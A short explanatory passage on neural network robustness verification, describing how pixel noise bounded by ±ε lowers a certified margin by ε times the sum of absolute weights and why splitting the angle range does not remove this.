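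Nor does the certificate cover arbitrary noise in the pixels. In the shifted row, black in column 5 and white in column 4 would give a margin of −0.8. No shift can produce this pattern, but noise could. A verifier can allow for both by adding a range of ±ε to every pixel. If the linear function below the margin has weights A₁ to A_n, the noise lowers the bound by

ε(|A₁| + … + |A_n|).

Cutting the angle into smaller ranges does not reduce the width of the noise. If the bound is still too low when the cells are very small, the program has to cut pixel ranges or split neurons, and the number of pixels matters again.
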